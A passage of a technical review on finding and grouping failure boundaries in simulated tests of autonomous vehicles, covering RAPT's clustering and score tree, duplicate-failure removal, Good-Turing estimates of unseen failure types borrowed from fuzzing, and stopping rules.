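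Search methods can also look faster than they are if the reported time leaves out training. In their SimFusion study, Sorokin and colleagues report 44 seconds per confirmed failure, or 62 seconds when the time to train the classifier is spread over six searches. A search guided by a surrogate model took 99 seconds, including training. Collecting SimFusion's training data took 7.4 hours, so the 18-second increase implies about 247 failures per search. With only one search, SimFusion would therefore take about 150 seconds per failure, and it would match the surrogate-guided search after about two searches. In one driving situation, the surrogate-guided search also spread its failures more evenly across failure types.

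Neither study measured how accurately a method locates a boundary. Betti and colleagues did in 2026, when they compared classifiers with the straddle rule, but they did not include RAPT's search. The comparisons have almost no baselines in common:

| Search | Compared with | What the comparison measured |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT's NNDV (Mullins) | Sobol design, LOLA-Voronoi, Gaussian-process search | share of a known boundary with a run nearby |
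| DeepJanus (Riccio and Tonella) | DLFuzz, on digits only | distance of boundary inputs from a reference |
| Pareto searches (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati) | random sampling | distance from known failures to those found |
| Random tree (Bak and colleagues) | random speed changes | crashes and distinct crashes |
| Classifier search (Betti and colleagues) | straddle rule | accuracy of the pass-or-fail map |
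| World model (*DreamTest*) | other surrogates, searches without one | new failures and behaviour clusters |
| SimFusion (Sorokin and colleagues) | single-simulator and surrogate-guided searches | confirmed failures, time and clusters |

These results can't show whether RAPT finds a boundary in fewer runs than DeepJanus, a classifier-based search or a tree search. Bak and colleagues cite an early RAPT paper among methods for finding the riskiest cases, but they did not run RAPT.

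The choice of test problem would also affect the result. Mullins's patchwork functions return only labels, which suits NNDV, but DeepJanus's product needs a gradual score to guide its search. The parking system would be fairer to both. It has a gradual score and only three parameters, and a dense grid has already mapped where it fails, so a tester could measure how far each method's results are from the edge of that region after the same number of runs. The tree search would still need a separate test, because it varies what happens during a run, while the parking scenarios are fixed at the start.

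## Grouping boundary cases into distinct modes

A search produces a long list of scenarios and scores. Each of RAPT's larger studies produced more than 120,000 usable runs, far too many for an engineer to replay. RAPT's identification stage shortens the list by sorting the runs into performance modes by their scores, splitting each mode into connected regions of the scenario space, and pairing neighbouring runs from different modes.

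### From scores to boundary pairs

If every score is yes or no, grouping is easy because each combination of scores is a performance mode. Scores such as distances and fuel levels are harder to group because the number of modes isn't known beforehand. For these, RAPT uses *mean shift*. For each run, the program centres a window of fixed radius on the run's scores, then repeatedly moves the window to the average of all the scores inside it until the window stops moving. Runs whose windows stop in the same place form one mode.

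The program then uses DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) to find connected regions within each mode. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius $\varepsilon_C$ and a minimum count $n_{\min}$. A run is a *core* run if at least $n_{\min}$ runs, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core runs within the radius of each other join the same cluster, and any other run within the radius of a core run joins that core run's cluster. DBSCAN labels the remaining runs as noise. Mullins chose these two methods because, unlike common alternatives such as k-means, they don't require the tester to know the number of modes or the shape of the regions.

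In an invented example, ten runs differ only in start time, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and each run's score is the vehicle's closest distance to a survey area.

| Run | Start time | Closest distance | Mode | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 10 m | reached | 1 |
| B | 0.12 | 20 m | reached | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 15 m | reached | 1 |
| D | 0.26 | 400 m | turned back | 2 |
| E | 0.34 | 420 m | turned back | 2 |
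| F | 0.42 | 410 m | turned back | 2 |
| G | 0.55 | 25 m | reached | 3 |
| H | 0.62 | 10 m | reached | 3 |
| I | 0.70 | 20 m | reached | 3 |
| J | 0.95 | 390 m | turned back | noise |

With a window radius of 50 metres, the window that starts on run A covers all six short distances, so it moves to their average, 16.7 metres, and stops. The windows of the other five short runs also stop there, and those of the four long runs stop at 405 metres, so there are two modes. An engineer chose the names in the table after looking at the runs. A radius of 500 metres would put all ten runs in one mode, and a radius of 5 metres would split the short distances into several modes, although navigation error alone could explain such small differences.

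With a DBSCAN radius of 0.1 and a minimum count of 3, run B is a core run because A and C are both within 0.1 of it, and the three form a cluster. D, E and F form a second cluster, and G, H and I form a third. Run J has no other "turned back" run within 0.1, so DBSCAN labels it as noise.

In the last step, the program finds each run's nearest neighbour in a cluster of a different mode. C and D are 0.06 apart and F and G are 0.13 apart, so with a distance threshold $D_\varepsilon$ of 0.1, only C and D become a boundary pair. The vehicle's behaviour also changes somewhere between F and G, but no runs are close enough together to show where. Run J is labelled as noise, so it is not paired. It could be a stray result or the only sample from a large region where the vehicle turns back, so an engineer should look through the noise runs before discarding them.

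### Settings that decide the result

For the mission with eighteen parameters, Mullins set the DBSCAN radius to 0.2 and the minimum count to 20. With unweighted distances, DBSCAN would label nearly every run as noise at these settings, since 850,000 evenly spread runs lie about 0.52 from their nearest neighbours. But RAPT multiplies each parameter by its estimated importance before clustering, which brings the runs closer together.

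The outcome therefore depends heavily on the weights. Suppose seven parameters had full weight and the rest had none. A run well inside the space would then have about 50 others within 0.2 of it, so most runs would be core runs. With eight parameters, the same run would have about 9 others within that distance, and almost every run would be noise. Mullins doesn't report how many runs DBSCAN labelled as noise, or how the clusters changed with the settings.

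The outcome also depends on which pairs count as close enough. RAPT's percentile rule keeps a pair if at most a chosen share $q$ of the pairs on the same type of boundary are closer. In the ten-run example, no pair is closer than C and D, and half of the pairs are closer than F and G. A $q$ of 20% keeps only C and D, and a $q$ of 80% keeps both pairs.

Mullins's thesis is inconsistent about whether $q$ was 20% or 80%. On a large data set, a $q$ of 80% keeps about four times as many pairs, and the additional pairs are all farther apart. Anyone repeating the study would have to try both. Also, because a percentile cutoff always keeps some pairs, RAPT will report the closest pairs between two modes as a boundary even if the modes are far apart in the data.

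### How accurate the grouping is

In 2017, Mullins and colleagues tested two ways of identifying boundary runs, using the three artificial functions from their search trials. One was the procedure above, and the other was a gradient filter, which keeps the 10% of runs where the score changes most steeply and clusters them with DBSCAN. The filter is simpler, but it doesn't show which mode lies on each side of a boundary. They applied both methods to evenly spread Latin hypercube runs so that a poor search could not affect the comparison.

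In the table, precision is the share of selected runs that lay near a known boundary. Recall is the share of runs near a known boundary that the method selected. The $F_1$ scores, which combine the two, are calculated from the published percentages.

| Function | Runs | Method | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2D (continuous score) | 5,000 | Gradient filter | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.65 |
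| | | Mean shift | 50.2% | 86.1% | 0.63 |
| Plates2D (discrete outcomes) | 5,000 | Gradient filter | 96.6% | 33.4% | 0.50 |
| | | Mean shift | 100% | 87.7% | 0.93 |
| Plates3D (discrete outcomes) | 15,000 | Gradient filter | 83.8% | 89.2% | 0.86 |
| | | Mean shift | 100% | 60.5% | 0.75 |

Mullins and colleagues conclude that the filter is more precise on continuous scores and that mean shift has better precision and recall on discrete ones. Their own results on Plates3D, which has discrete outcomes, contradict the claim about recall, since mean shift found 60.5% of the runs near a boundary and the filter found 89.2%.

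The filter's recall depends largely on its fixed 10% share. If DBSCAN discarded none of the runs that the filter kept, the Plates2D percentages imply that about 1,450 of the 5,000 runs lay near a boundary. The filter kept only 500, so its recall could not have exceeded 35%. On Plates3D, about 9.4% of the runs lay near a boundary, just under the filter's share. A tester with a real vehicle doesn't know what percentage of runs lie near a boundary and could easily choose a share that is far too small.

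Mean shift's perfect precision on the two patchwork functions also follows partly from how it selects runs. If two nearby runs have different labels, a wall must lie between them, so both are close to a boundary. Its lower recall on Plates3D is probably due to the wider spacing between runs. Neighbours were typically about 0.022 apart, compared with 0.007 on Plates2D, so fewer runs near a wall had a neighbour on the other side within the distance threshold. Matching the Plates2D spacing in three dimensions would take about 480,000 runs. On Custom2D, where scores change gradually, mean shift still has to divide the slope into modes somewhere, and half of the runs it selected were not near a true boundary.

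These tests had at most three parameters. They give little indication of how accurate the grouping was for the underwater mission, where the true boundaries are unknown.

### The score tree

Sorting runs by mission success and safety success hides any change that leaves both the same. Suppose a mission requires the vehicle to reach a waypoint and transmit its data. In one region of the scenario space, the vehicle reaches the waypoint but arrives too late to transmit. In the region next to it, the vehicle skips the waypoint and transmits on time. The mission fails in both regions, so a map of mission success shows them as one failure region. The edge between them is a *sub-boundary*, a boundary in a lower-level score that doesn't appear in the overall result.

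RAPT finds sub-boundaries using a *score tree* that the test engineer writes. The lowest level of the tree contains measured quantities, such as the closest distance to a waypoint or the time spent surveying. A threshold usually turns each measurement into a sub-score, such as whether the vehicle reached the waypoint. The sub-scores combine into results for groups of tasks, which combine into mission success or safety success. Safety success has separate branches for obstacles, no-go areas and the recovery point.

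Clustering on every score at once would take too long, and with so many scores the runs would be too far apart to form clusters. RAPT therefore works down the tree:

1. The program groups all runs by mission success and safety success.
2. It takes each group separately and divides it by the scores one level down.
3. At each level, it pairs runs from different groups if each is the other's nearest neighbour.
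4. It repeats this within every new group until it reaches the bottom of the tree or the group no longer divides.

Later steps are quick because the groups shrink. Mullins and colleagues estimate that for $m$ scores and $n$ runs, computation grows as $mn^2$, compared with $m^2n^2$ for clustering on all scores together. Mullins developed the method on an artificial function with two parameters and twelve scores. The tree had four modes at the top, which split into 27 at the bottom.

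On the underwater mission, the method found 153 types of sub-cluster in 853,000 runs. The thesis and the 2019 article both say the tree had 66 "leaf" metrics (measurements at the lowest level). But the article's timing chart shows 2, 7, 19 and 38 scores on the four levels, for a total of 66, so that figure is more likely the size of the whole tree.

Both publications report that sub-clustering took about 20 seconds on a separate set of 863,000 runs, while the original method took about two hours with all 66 scores. They call this a 200-fold saving, although two hours is 360 times 20 seconds. The chart's caption, however, gives the size of the data set as 30,000 runs. By the estimate above, 863,000 runs would take more than 800 times as long as 30,000, so 20 seconds is not a reliable estimate for the larger number. The advantage over the original method is more credible because it follows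 from how the work grows with the number of scores.

### What the 153 types are

As published, the sub-clustering algorithm groups runs only by their scores. It leaves out DBSCAN and the distance threshold, so one type can cover several unconnected regions, and the runs in a pair can be far apart. In the ten-run example, runs I and J, which are 0.25 apart, would become a pair because each is the other's nearest neighbour in the opposite mode.

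Distant pairs are also common in practice. NNDV concentrates its runs near the boundaries of the scores it searches on, normally mission and safety success, but sub-boundaries often lie deep inside a failure region, where there are few runs. Mullins therefore recommends a second search on the sub-scores that turn out to matter.

An engineer can also ask for the boundary of a single score, such as whether the vehicle entered the first no-go area. The program collects all groups with the same value of that score and merges their pairs. The published procedure seems to leave some pairs out, because it collects them from the level of the tree where the score appears, and the runs in each group at that level already have the same overall result. If entering the no-go area is the only thing that turns a safe run into an unsafe one, the pair is stored at the top of the tree and left out of the merged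 boundary. Adding the top-level pairs in which that score also changes fixes this.

The sub-boundaries can be more informative than the main boundaries. Mullins and colleagues compare a pair of runs based on yes-or-no scores with a pair based on measured distances. In the first pair, the vehicle follows almost the same path in both runs but touches a no-go area in one of them. In the second pair, the software decides to head for the recovery point at a different moment in each run.

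Each type is a combination of scores, and many combinations describe the same behaviour. The team selected five sub-boundaries from the field-test data for live tests. Mullins describes most of the others as permutations, such as the same survey areas in a different order or a collision that coincided with an abandoned mission. Some of the rest came from software faults that appeared only at random. The tree divides the runs into 153 types, but there are probably far fewer distinct behaviours.

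### Removing duplicate failures

Searches that look only for failures also produce repetitive results. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) generated traffic scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving software, checked for five kinds of violation, and used DBSCAN to group similar violations within each kind. It compared collisions by the car's location and speed, the side of the car that was hit, and the other road user's type, size and speed. It compared other violations mostly by location, speed, duration and severity.

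| Violation | Before grouping | After grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 122 | 62 |
| Speeding | 1,088 | 208 |
| Fast acceleration | 221 | 71 |
| Hard braking | 1,514 | 240 |
| Unsafe lane change | 2,672 | 565 |
| Total | 5,617 | 1,146 |

Four out of five violations were duplicates by this measure. The totals add up twenty searches, five on each of four maps. The program removed duplicates only within each search, so a violation found in all five searches of a map counts as five unique violations.

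Three of the authors manually checked the clusters from a third of the study's searches. They compared the same features that DBSCAN had used, replayed the scenarios, and judged the grouping correct. This is good evidence that the violations in a cluster look alike, but it can't show that they have the same cause. Some causes probably appear in several clusters, because location is one of the features, so a single mistake that Apollo makes at two junctions counts as two violations.

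Humeniuk and colleagues grouped highway collisions by what happened before the crash. They turned each run into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and linked each sequence to the ones most similar to it. The Leiden algorithm then divided this network into communities, groups with many links inside and few to the outside. For each driving system, this reduced about 200 distinct failures to about 12 patterns, which the team studied by hand to identify weaknesses in the controller.

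Sequences of events are easier to interpret than combinations of scores, and two crashes on different stretches of road can fall into the same group. But the groups can only reflect events on the list. If the list contains only the other car's manoeuvres, crashes where the controller brakes late can end up in the same group as crashes where it steers the wrong way.

The number of groups or pairs is also a poor measure of how well a search worked. *A Multi-output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation* (2025) applies DBSCAN and nearest-neighbour pairing to tests of several drones flying together. It finds 321 boundary pairs with a conventional model and 319 with its improved one, but the improved model's pairs locate the boundary more precisely because they are closer together and more evenly distributed.

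### Whether a cluster has a single cause

In RAPT's eighteen-parameter study, one fault appeared on two types of boundary. The vehicle steered by a potential field, a method in which goals attract the vehicle and obstacles repel it. The vehicle can get trapped where the two effects cancel out. Mullins examined a pair of runs on the boundary between total success and total failure. The vehicle followed the same path in both runs until it reached a barrier, which it got around in only one of them. The pair with different transmission windows, in which the vehicle got stuck between the barriers and the no-go region in one run, lies on the boundary between safety success and mission success. Grouping by scores separates these pairs, although Mullins attributes both to the same weakness in the steering method.

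Several faults can also share one mode. In the field-test data, a vehicle that passed close to a no-go area might or might not enter it, and Mullins lists four possible reasons: weaknesses in the navigation software, errors in commanding the vehicle, the current, and errors in the estimated position. The safety score is the same in each case. Most pairs on this boundary differed only slightly in path, and the software's decisions did not change. A tester could separate some of the causes by adding a measurement to the tree, such as the error in the estimated position when the vehicle entered the area, but this only works for causes the tester has already thought of.

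Mullins and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 article that black-box testing makes it hard to tell whether the software has switched to a new behaviour. The tester sees only the path and the scores, which can be the same for different decisions.

The cause of a failure may also lie outside the system under test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found failures that occurred in one simulator but not in another, and recommends running at least the final set of failures in a second simulator. A tester can also fit decision rules to the scenarios on which the simulators disagree to find the conditions, such as road shape, under which this happens.

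To show that two clusters have the same cause, an engineer has to change something and rerun the scenarios. If a single correction to the software removes the failures in both clusters, they probably had the same cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that automates part of this work by rerunning a failed scenario many times with altered software settings and physical conditions. The scenario must replay reliably, and the tester needs access to the software's settings, which may not be possible with proprietary software.

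Even a reliable replay may point to the wrong component. The same paper cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, which found that failures often involve several communicating components even when the repair changes only one file. In one Apollo collision that Huai and colleagues traced, a slow vehicle was driving straight ahead in its lane, but Apollo's prediction module predicted that it would leave the road to the left. The planning module therefore kept the car at 30 km/h with only 7 metres between the two vehicles, and began to plan a stop too late to avoid a collision. Clustering by speed, location and type of impact would group this crash with similar rear-end collisions, including any in which the prediction was right and the planning module braked too late.

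## Telling whether failure regions have been missed

If every run missed a failure region, the data contain no sign of it, so grouping the failures cannot reveal it. A tester can still calculate how large a missed region could be, but the calculation depends on how the search chose its runs.

### The chance that every run misses

Suppose a failure region takes up a fraction $v$ of the scenario space, and the tester draws scenarios independently and uniformly, so that every scenario is equally likely. One run misses the region with probability $1-v$. Because the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply:

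$$P(\text{all } N \text{ runs miss}) = (1-v)^N \approx e^{-Nv}.$$

With $v = 0.0001$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the tester expects one hit but has a 37% chance of getting none. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires about $3/v$ runs, or 30,000 here.

The 95% applies to one region at a time. If the space contains twenty separate regions of that size, 30,000 runs will miss one of them on average. A region's shape and position make no difference.

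Space-filling designs differ slightly because their runs are not independent. A Latin hypercube of $N$ runs puts exactly one run in each of $N$ equal slices of every parameter, so it is certain to hit a failure that depends on a single parameter and covers at least $2/N$ of its range. Independent runs would miss such a failure 14% of the time.

### Why the number of relevant parameters matters

A parameter that has no effect on a failure drops out of the calculation, because the region spans that parameter's whole range. The share of the space therefore depends on how many parameters the failure involves and how much of each range it covers:

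| Parameters involved | Share of the space, 10% of each range | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit | Share of the space, half of each range | Runs for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | 25% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 13 | 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.012% | 24,500 |
| 18 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00038% | 785,000 |

A region that spans half of each of eighteen parameter ranges holds only 3.8 millionths of the space. A million uniformly sampled runs would put about four in it and would miss it 2% of the time. If the region spanned 40% of each range, a million runs would miss it 93% of the time. If a failure depends on only two parameters, a few hundred runs will usually find it even if it covers only a tenth of each of their ranges.

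Uniform sampling therefore finds simple failures well, such as a battery too low for the current, but is nearly useless for failures that require a dozen parameters to fall within narrow limits at once. Testers rarely know beforehand which kind of failure a vehicle has.

### What the 2017 runs could have found

For the field test at Keyport, Mullins split 150,000 simulated runs into 30,000 for a global search and 120,000 for an adaptive one. If the global runs were uniform and all of them finished, they had at least a 95% chance of hitting any given region larger than about one ten-thousandth of the space. Only 82% of the 150,000 runs were usable. If the global runs were usable at the same rate, the region would have to be larger than about one eight-thousandth of the space for the same chance.

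In thirteen parameters, a region that fills one ten-thousandth of the space and is equally wide in each parameter spans 49% of every range. Doubling the global runs to 60,000 would reduce the smallest width they can detect only to 47%, whereas it would halve that width for a failure that depends on one parameter. Extra uniform runs would therefore do little to help find compact regions in many parameters.

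A run could also land in a failure region without anyone noticing the region. In the field-test data, 57% of the runs broke a safety rule, so if the global runs failed at the same rate, a single run in an unknown region would be one of about 17,000 failures. It would stand out only if its scores differed from the rest. DBSCAN, which RAPT uses to find connected regions, would not help with so few runs. Mullins used a minimum count of 20 in his larger study, and a region would need about 28 expected runs to have a 95% chance of reaching it. With 30,000 runs, such a region would take up nearly a thousandth of the space, nine times the earlier limit.

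### Why adaptive runs do not count towards the total

The limit cannot be lowered to one fifty-thousandth by putting all 150,000 runs into the formula, because the formula requires every run to have the same chance $v$ of landing in the region, whatever the earlier runs found. An adaptive search deliberately breaks this requirement. RAPT's NNDV rule gives no value to places where all the neighbouring runs agree, so its chance of landing in a pocket inside a safe area can be close to zero. Near a known boundary, the chance is much higher than $v$. The formula's limit is therefore too high for regions beside the known boundary and too low for isolated ones, which are the ones testers worry about.

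A separate uniform sample avoids the problem. After the adaptive search, the tester uses the map to predict the outcomes of, say, 3,000 new scenarios drawn at random, and then runs them. If every prediction is right, the map is wrong in less than 0.1% of the space, with 95% confidence. With one wrong prediction, the limit is about 0.16%. These limits hold regardless of how the search chose its runs or which model was used to make the map. For two-hour missions, the check takes two and a half days on a hundred machines.

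Any map will make some wrong predictions because its boundaries are slightly out of place. The tester should sort these errors by distance from the nearest known boundary. An error beside a boundary probably means that the boundary is a little off, while a failure far inside a supposedly safe area suggests a missed failure region. If the tester uses the wrongly predicted runs to correct the map, they will need a new sample to check it.

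To estimate a failure rate in use instead, the tester would have to sample from the conditions the vehicle is likely to meet.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

When a vehicle fails often and in many ways, the tester also wants to know whether the runs have missed any kinds of failure. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. He applied it to fuzzing, which tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input counts as an animal, and each distinct program behaviour, such as the path taken through the code, counts as a species.

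The main tool is the Good-Turing estimate. Let $n$ be the number of runs and $f_1$ the number of types that occurred exactly once, known as *singletons*. The estimated chance that the next run produces a type nobody has seen is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is because a run picked at random from the data would have revealed a new type, given the other $n-1$ runs, only if it was a singleton, which happens with probability $f_1/n$. Algebraically, if type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of singletons is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, the expected total probability of the types still unseen after $n-1$ runs.

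Suppose 30,000 uniform missions produce 150 types of outcome, of which 12 occurred once and 8 occurred twice. The estimated chance that the next run produces a new type is 12/30,000, or 0.04%, which is about one run in 2,500. Böhme also uses the Chao1 estimator, which gives the number of unseen types as roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here that is 144/16, or 9.

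Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing a widely used image library with a tool called AFL:

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Singletons | Chance of a new path per input | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | | | 5,408 |

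The estimated totals for 12 and 24 hours, which follow from Böhme's formula and counts, performed poorly. After a day, the estimate was about 5,200 paths, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop then because an estimated 98% of the paths had been found. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. The Good-Turing estimates agree better with later results. They imply one new path per 142,000 inputs at 12 hours and one per 1.3 million at 24 hours, and between those times AFL found about one per 400,000. It is probably safer for a tester to report the chance that the next input reveals a new failure type than the total number of failure types.

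Böhme also uses the estimate as an upper bound on the risk of an unseen error when no run has failed, since any error would be a new type. The bound is correct but loose. With no crash in 124.8 million inputs, the miss formula gives an upper bound of about 2.4 in a hundred million on the chance of a crash, at 95% confidence and under the same assumption that the sampling doesn't change. The Good-Turing figure is about thirty times higher. Counting runs is enough for a system that has never failed in uniform testing, and Good-Turing becomes useful once there are many types of outcome.

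### What counts as a type

The estimate depends on how the tester classifies runs. If every small difference in path counts as a new type, nearly all runs are singletons and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only types are success and failure, it drops to zero once each has occurred twice. Two unconnected failure regions with the same scores also count as one type, so the estimate does not account for a second region whose failures look like those in the first.

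Defining types by connected regions doesn't solve this if DBSCAN groups the runs. With a minimum count of 20, a region with one run never becomes a cluster, so $f_1$ is always zero and the estimate would be zero even if the runs had missed regions. RAPT's sub-clustering by scores doesn't use DBSCAN and can produce singletons, so it is the better basis for the estimate.

The Good-Turing estimate can also go wrong when one run can show several types. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which a program enters a rarely used part of its code for the first time on the 100th run. The number of code blocks seen only once (singletons) jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 0.03.

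They tested this on eight programs, using random inputs without feedback, by continuing each test for as long again and counting the runs that reached new code. These are the counts from one test of Freetype2, a library that draws fonts:

| Time | Code blocks seen once | Runs containing them | Runs that reached new code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 10 minutes | 207 | 55 | 52 |
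| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

Each of the first two counts is a prediction of the last one. Counting runs is clearly better, though the average error fell by 98% on one program and by only 5% on another.

The same problem would arise with RAPT's tree of 66 scores if a tester treated every score as a separate type. One early abort can change a dozen scores, so a single unusual run would look like a dozen discoveries. If the tester instead treats each full combination of scores as one type, each run has exactly one type and the two counts agree.

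### Corrections for searches that adapt

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents Böhme's approach as independent of the technique that generates the tests. But the estimate assumes that each type keeps the same probability throughout, which is untrue of most fuzzers. When AFL finds an input that takes a new path, it keeps the input and varies it, so related paths become more likely. Böhme acknowledged this in 2018 but expected the effect to fade over a long test, and his forecasts of how much code AFL would reach were mostly accurate. The largest error came early in the test, when AFL had reached 70.5% of the code after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but AFL reached 83.3%.

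Böhme was less optimistic in later work with Liyanage and Wüstholz. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) found that the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer adapts. An engineer who relies on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level.

Lee and Böhme describe two corrections from this line of work. The first counts only the singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last changed its set of starting inputs, but it sometimes still underestimates. The second keeps separate records for each starting input and weights them by how often the fuzzer now uses that input. Suppose a fuzzer spends 80% of its runs on input A, which has produced 2 singletons in 8,000 runs, and 20% on a recent addition B, which has produced 10 in 200. The weighted estimate is $0.8 \times 2/8{,}000 + 0.2 \times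 10/200$, or about 1%. Pooling all runs gives at most 12/8,200, or 0.15%, because B accounts for a much smaller share of past runs than of coming ones. In tests on adaptive fuzzers, combining the second correction with the counting of runs cut the error by up to a factor of ten.

RAPT's search has no starting inputs, so neither correction carries over directly. More fundamentally, both corrections estimate the chance that *the search* will find something new. If the search never samples the middle of a safe area, it has no chance of finding a pocket of failures there, and even a perfectly corrected estimate would be zero. A tester can use the estimate to judge when the same search is no longer worth continuing. To estimate how much of the scenario space holds unseen outcomes, the tester should calculate $f_1/n$ from uniform runs alone.

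The estimators may also be unreliable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to check twelve estimators of the total number of reachable code elements. Part of the plan uses generated programs for which the true number is known. For 32 real programs, where it isn't known, the plan is to group the same runs into different time intervals, such as 5, 15 or 60 minutes, and see whether the estimates stay consistent. A tester with 30,000 missions could do the same by grouping them in hundreds and then in thousands. If the two estimates of the number of outcome types differ widely, neither deserves much trust.

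### Rules for when to stop

The simplest rule, stopping when nothing new has turned up for a while, is unreliable. In Böhme's data, the fuzzer AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier at the 12-hour mark, but only 31 seconds earlier at 24 hours, although new paths had by then become about nine times rarer. The time since the last discovery could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

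Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to test a newer rule. Its proposers claim that the bias from adaptation is minimal once the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, and that from then on the types seen once outnumber the unseen types. The second claim has been proven for the case where all types are equally likely. With 1,000 such types, the two numbers become equal after about 2,000 runs, when roughly 270 types have been seen once and 135 are still unseen.

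Failures are seldom so evenly spread. If a system has ten common outcomes and one failure that occurs once in a million runs, every common outcome will have appeared many times after a few hundred runs. Both counts will then be zero, and therefore equal, while the rare failure is still unseen. The rule may work reasonably well for code, where rare elements are plentiful, and Attanayake and colleagues will test this by comparing adaptive with purely random fuzzing. It would end the search too soon for a vehicle that nearly always succeeds.

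Stopping rules based on a surrogate model have a similar weakness, because the model's uncertainty depends on its estimate of how smooth the score is. Suppose neighbouring runs along one parameter are 0.1 apart and all score about 1, the failure threshold is 0, and the fitted model has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the scores. Halfway between two runs, the model's standard deviation is then 0.011, which puts the threshold about 90 standard deviations below the predicted score. A failure region 0.04 wide could still fit between the runs. Meeting such a rule is a good reason to stop refining the boundaries already found, but it is not evidence that there are no others.

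### Gaps between runs

A gap measure gives the largest distance from any point in the scenario space to the nearest run. It depends only on where the runs are, not on their outcomes, so it applies to adaptive runs as well as uniform ones. If no point is more than 0.05 from a run, every failure region that contains a ball of radius 0.05 has been hit. This is certain, whereas the miss formula gives only a probability.

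As with the cut-off distances in the search for self-righting robots, the number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. With RAPT's thirteen, even a gap of 0.5 takes at least 9,000 runs, and a gap of 0.25 takes at least 74 million. Runs with a small gap can also miss thin regions. A strip 0.01 wide that crosses a two-parameter space has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1, so uniform runs hit both equally often. But the strip contains no ball with a radius above 0.005, so a gap of 0.05 doesn't guarantee that any run has hit it.

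It is more practical to look for gaps in a few parameters at a time. Cut each of RAPT's thirteen ranges into tenths, ignoring for simplicity that the order of the survey areas has only six values. The 30,000 global runs, if uniform, would then be distributed as follows:

| Parameters considered together | Combinations of parameters | Cells in all | Average runs per cell | Cells with no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
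| 2 | 78 | 7,800 | 300 | none |
| 3 | 286 | 286,000 | 30 | none |
| 4 | 715 | 7.15 million | 3 | about 356,000 |

A tester can count the empty cells for any set of runs and fill them with extra scenarios. An occupied cell is weaker evidence of coverage than an empty cell is of a gap, because a single run tests only one setting of the other parameters.

### Agreement between independent searches

If two searches find mostly the same failure regions, there are presumably few others. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them are in a second. If one search finds $a$ regions, the other finds $b$, and $m$ are common to both, the estimated total is $ab/m$. For example, if $a = 12$, $b = 10$ and $m = 8$, the estimated total is 15. The searches have found 14 regions between them, so about one is missing.

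The formula wrongly assumes that all regions are equally easy to find. Suppose a vehicle has ten large failure regions that every search finds, and ten small ones that each search independently has a one-in-three chance of finding. Two searches find 13.3 regions each on average, with 11.1 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 16. Together the searches find 15.6 on average, so the tester would conclude that hardly any regions are missing, when 4.4 are.

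This check is weakest when it repeats the same adaptive search with different random starting runs, because both searches have the same blind spots. Comparing an adaptive search with a uniform sample is better, but small regions are still harder for both to find, so the estimated total is best treated as a minimum. Disagreement between the two is more informative, because a region that only one search found proves that the other missed it.

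### Scenarios outside the parameters

All these calculations cover only the scenario space that the tester defined, so they cannot account for failures outside it. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzing, where estimates cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

When the tester holds a condition constant, such as the tidal current, every run lies in a single slice of the larger space that includes that condition. If a failure region doesn't touch the slice, each run's chance $v$ of hitting it is zero, so the miss formula gives a $(1-0)^N = 1$ chance of missing it for any $N$. The same applies to failures that occur only in scenarios the tester rejected as invalid, or only through physical effects the simulator leaves out.

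No statistic from the completed runs can reveal a failure that depends on a parameter left out of the search, because the runs would look the same whether or not the failure existed. A tester can look for such failures in accident records, ask people who operate similar vehicles, or add a parameter and search again. Live runs can also expose some of them, because conditions at sea vary in ways the chosen parameters leave out.

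## Choosing live tests from a simulated boundary

The Keyport range allowed the RAPT team 24 live runs during its test of 14 to 17 November 2017. The 150,000 simulated runs of the team's thirteen-parameter mission had produced about 123,000 usable results. The team had to pick about ten scenarios from these to represent the whole map.

### Five pairs for 24 runs

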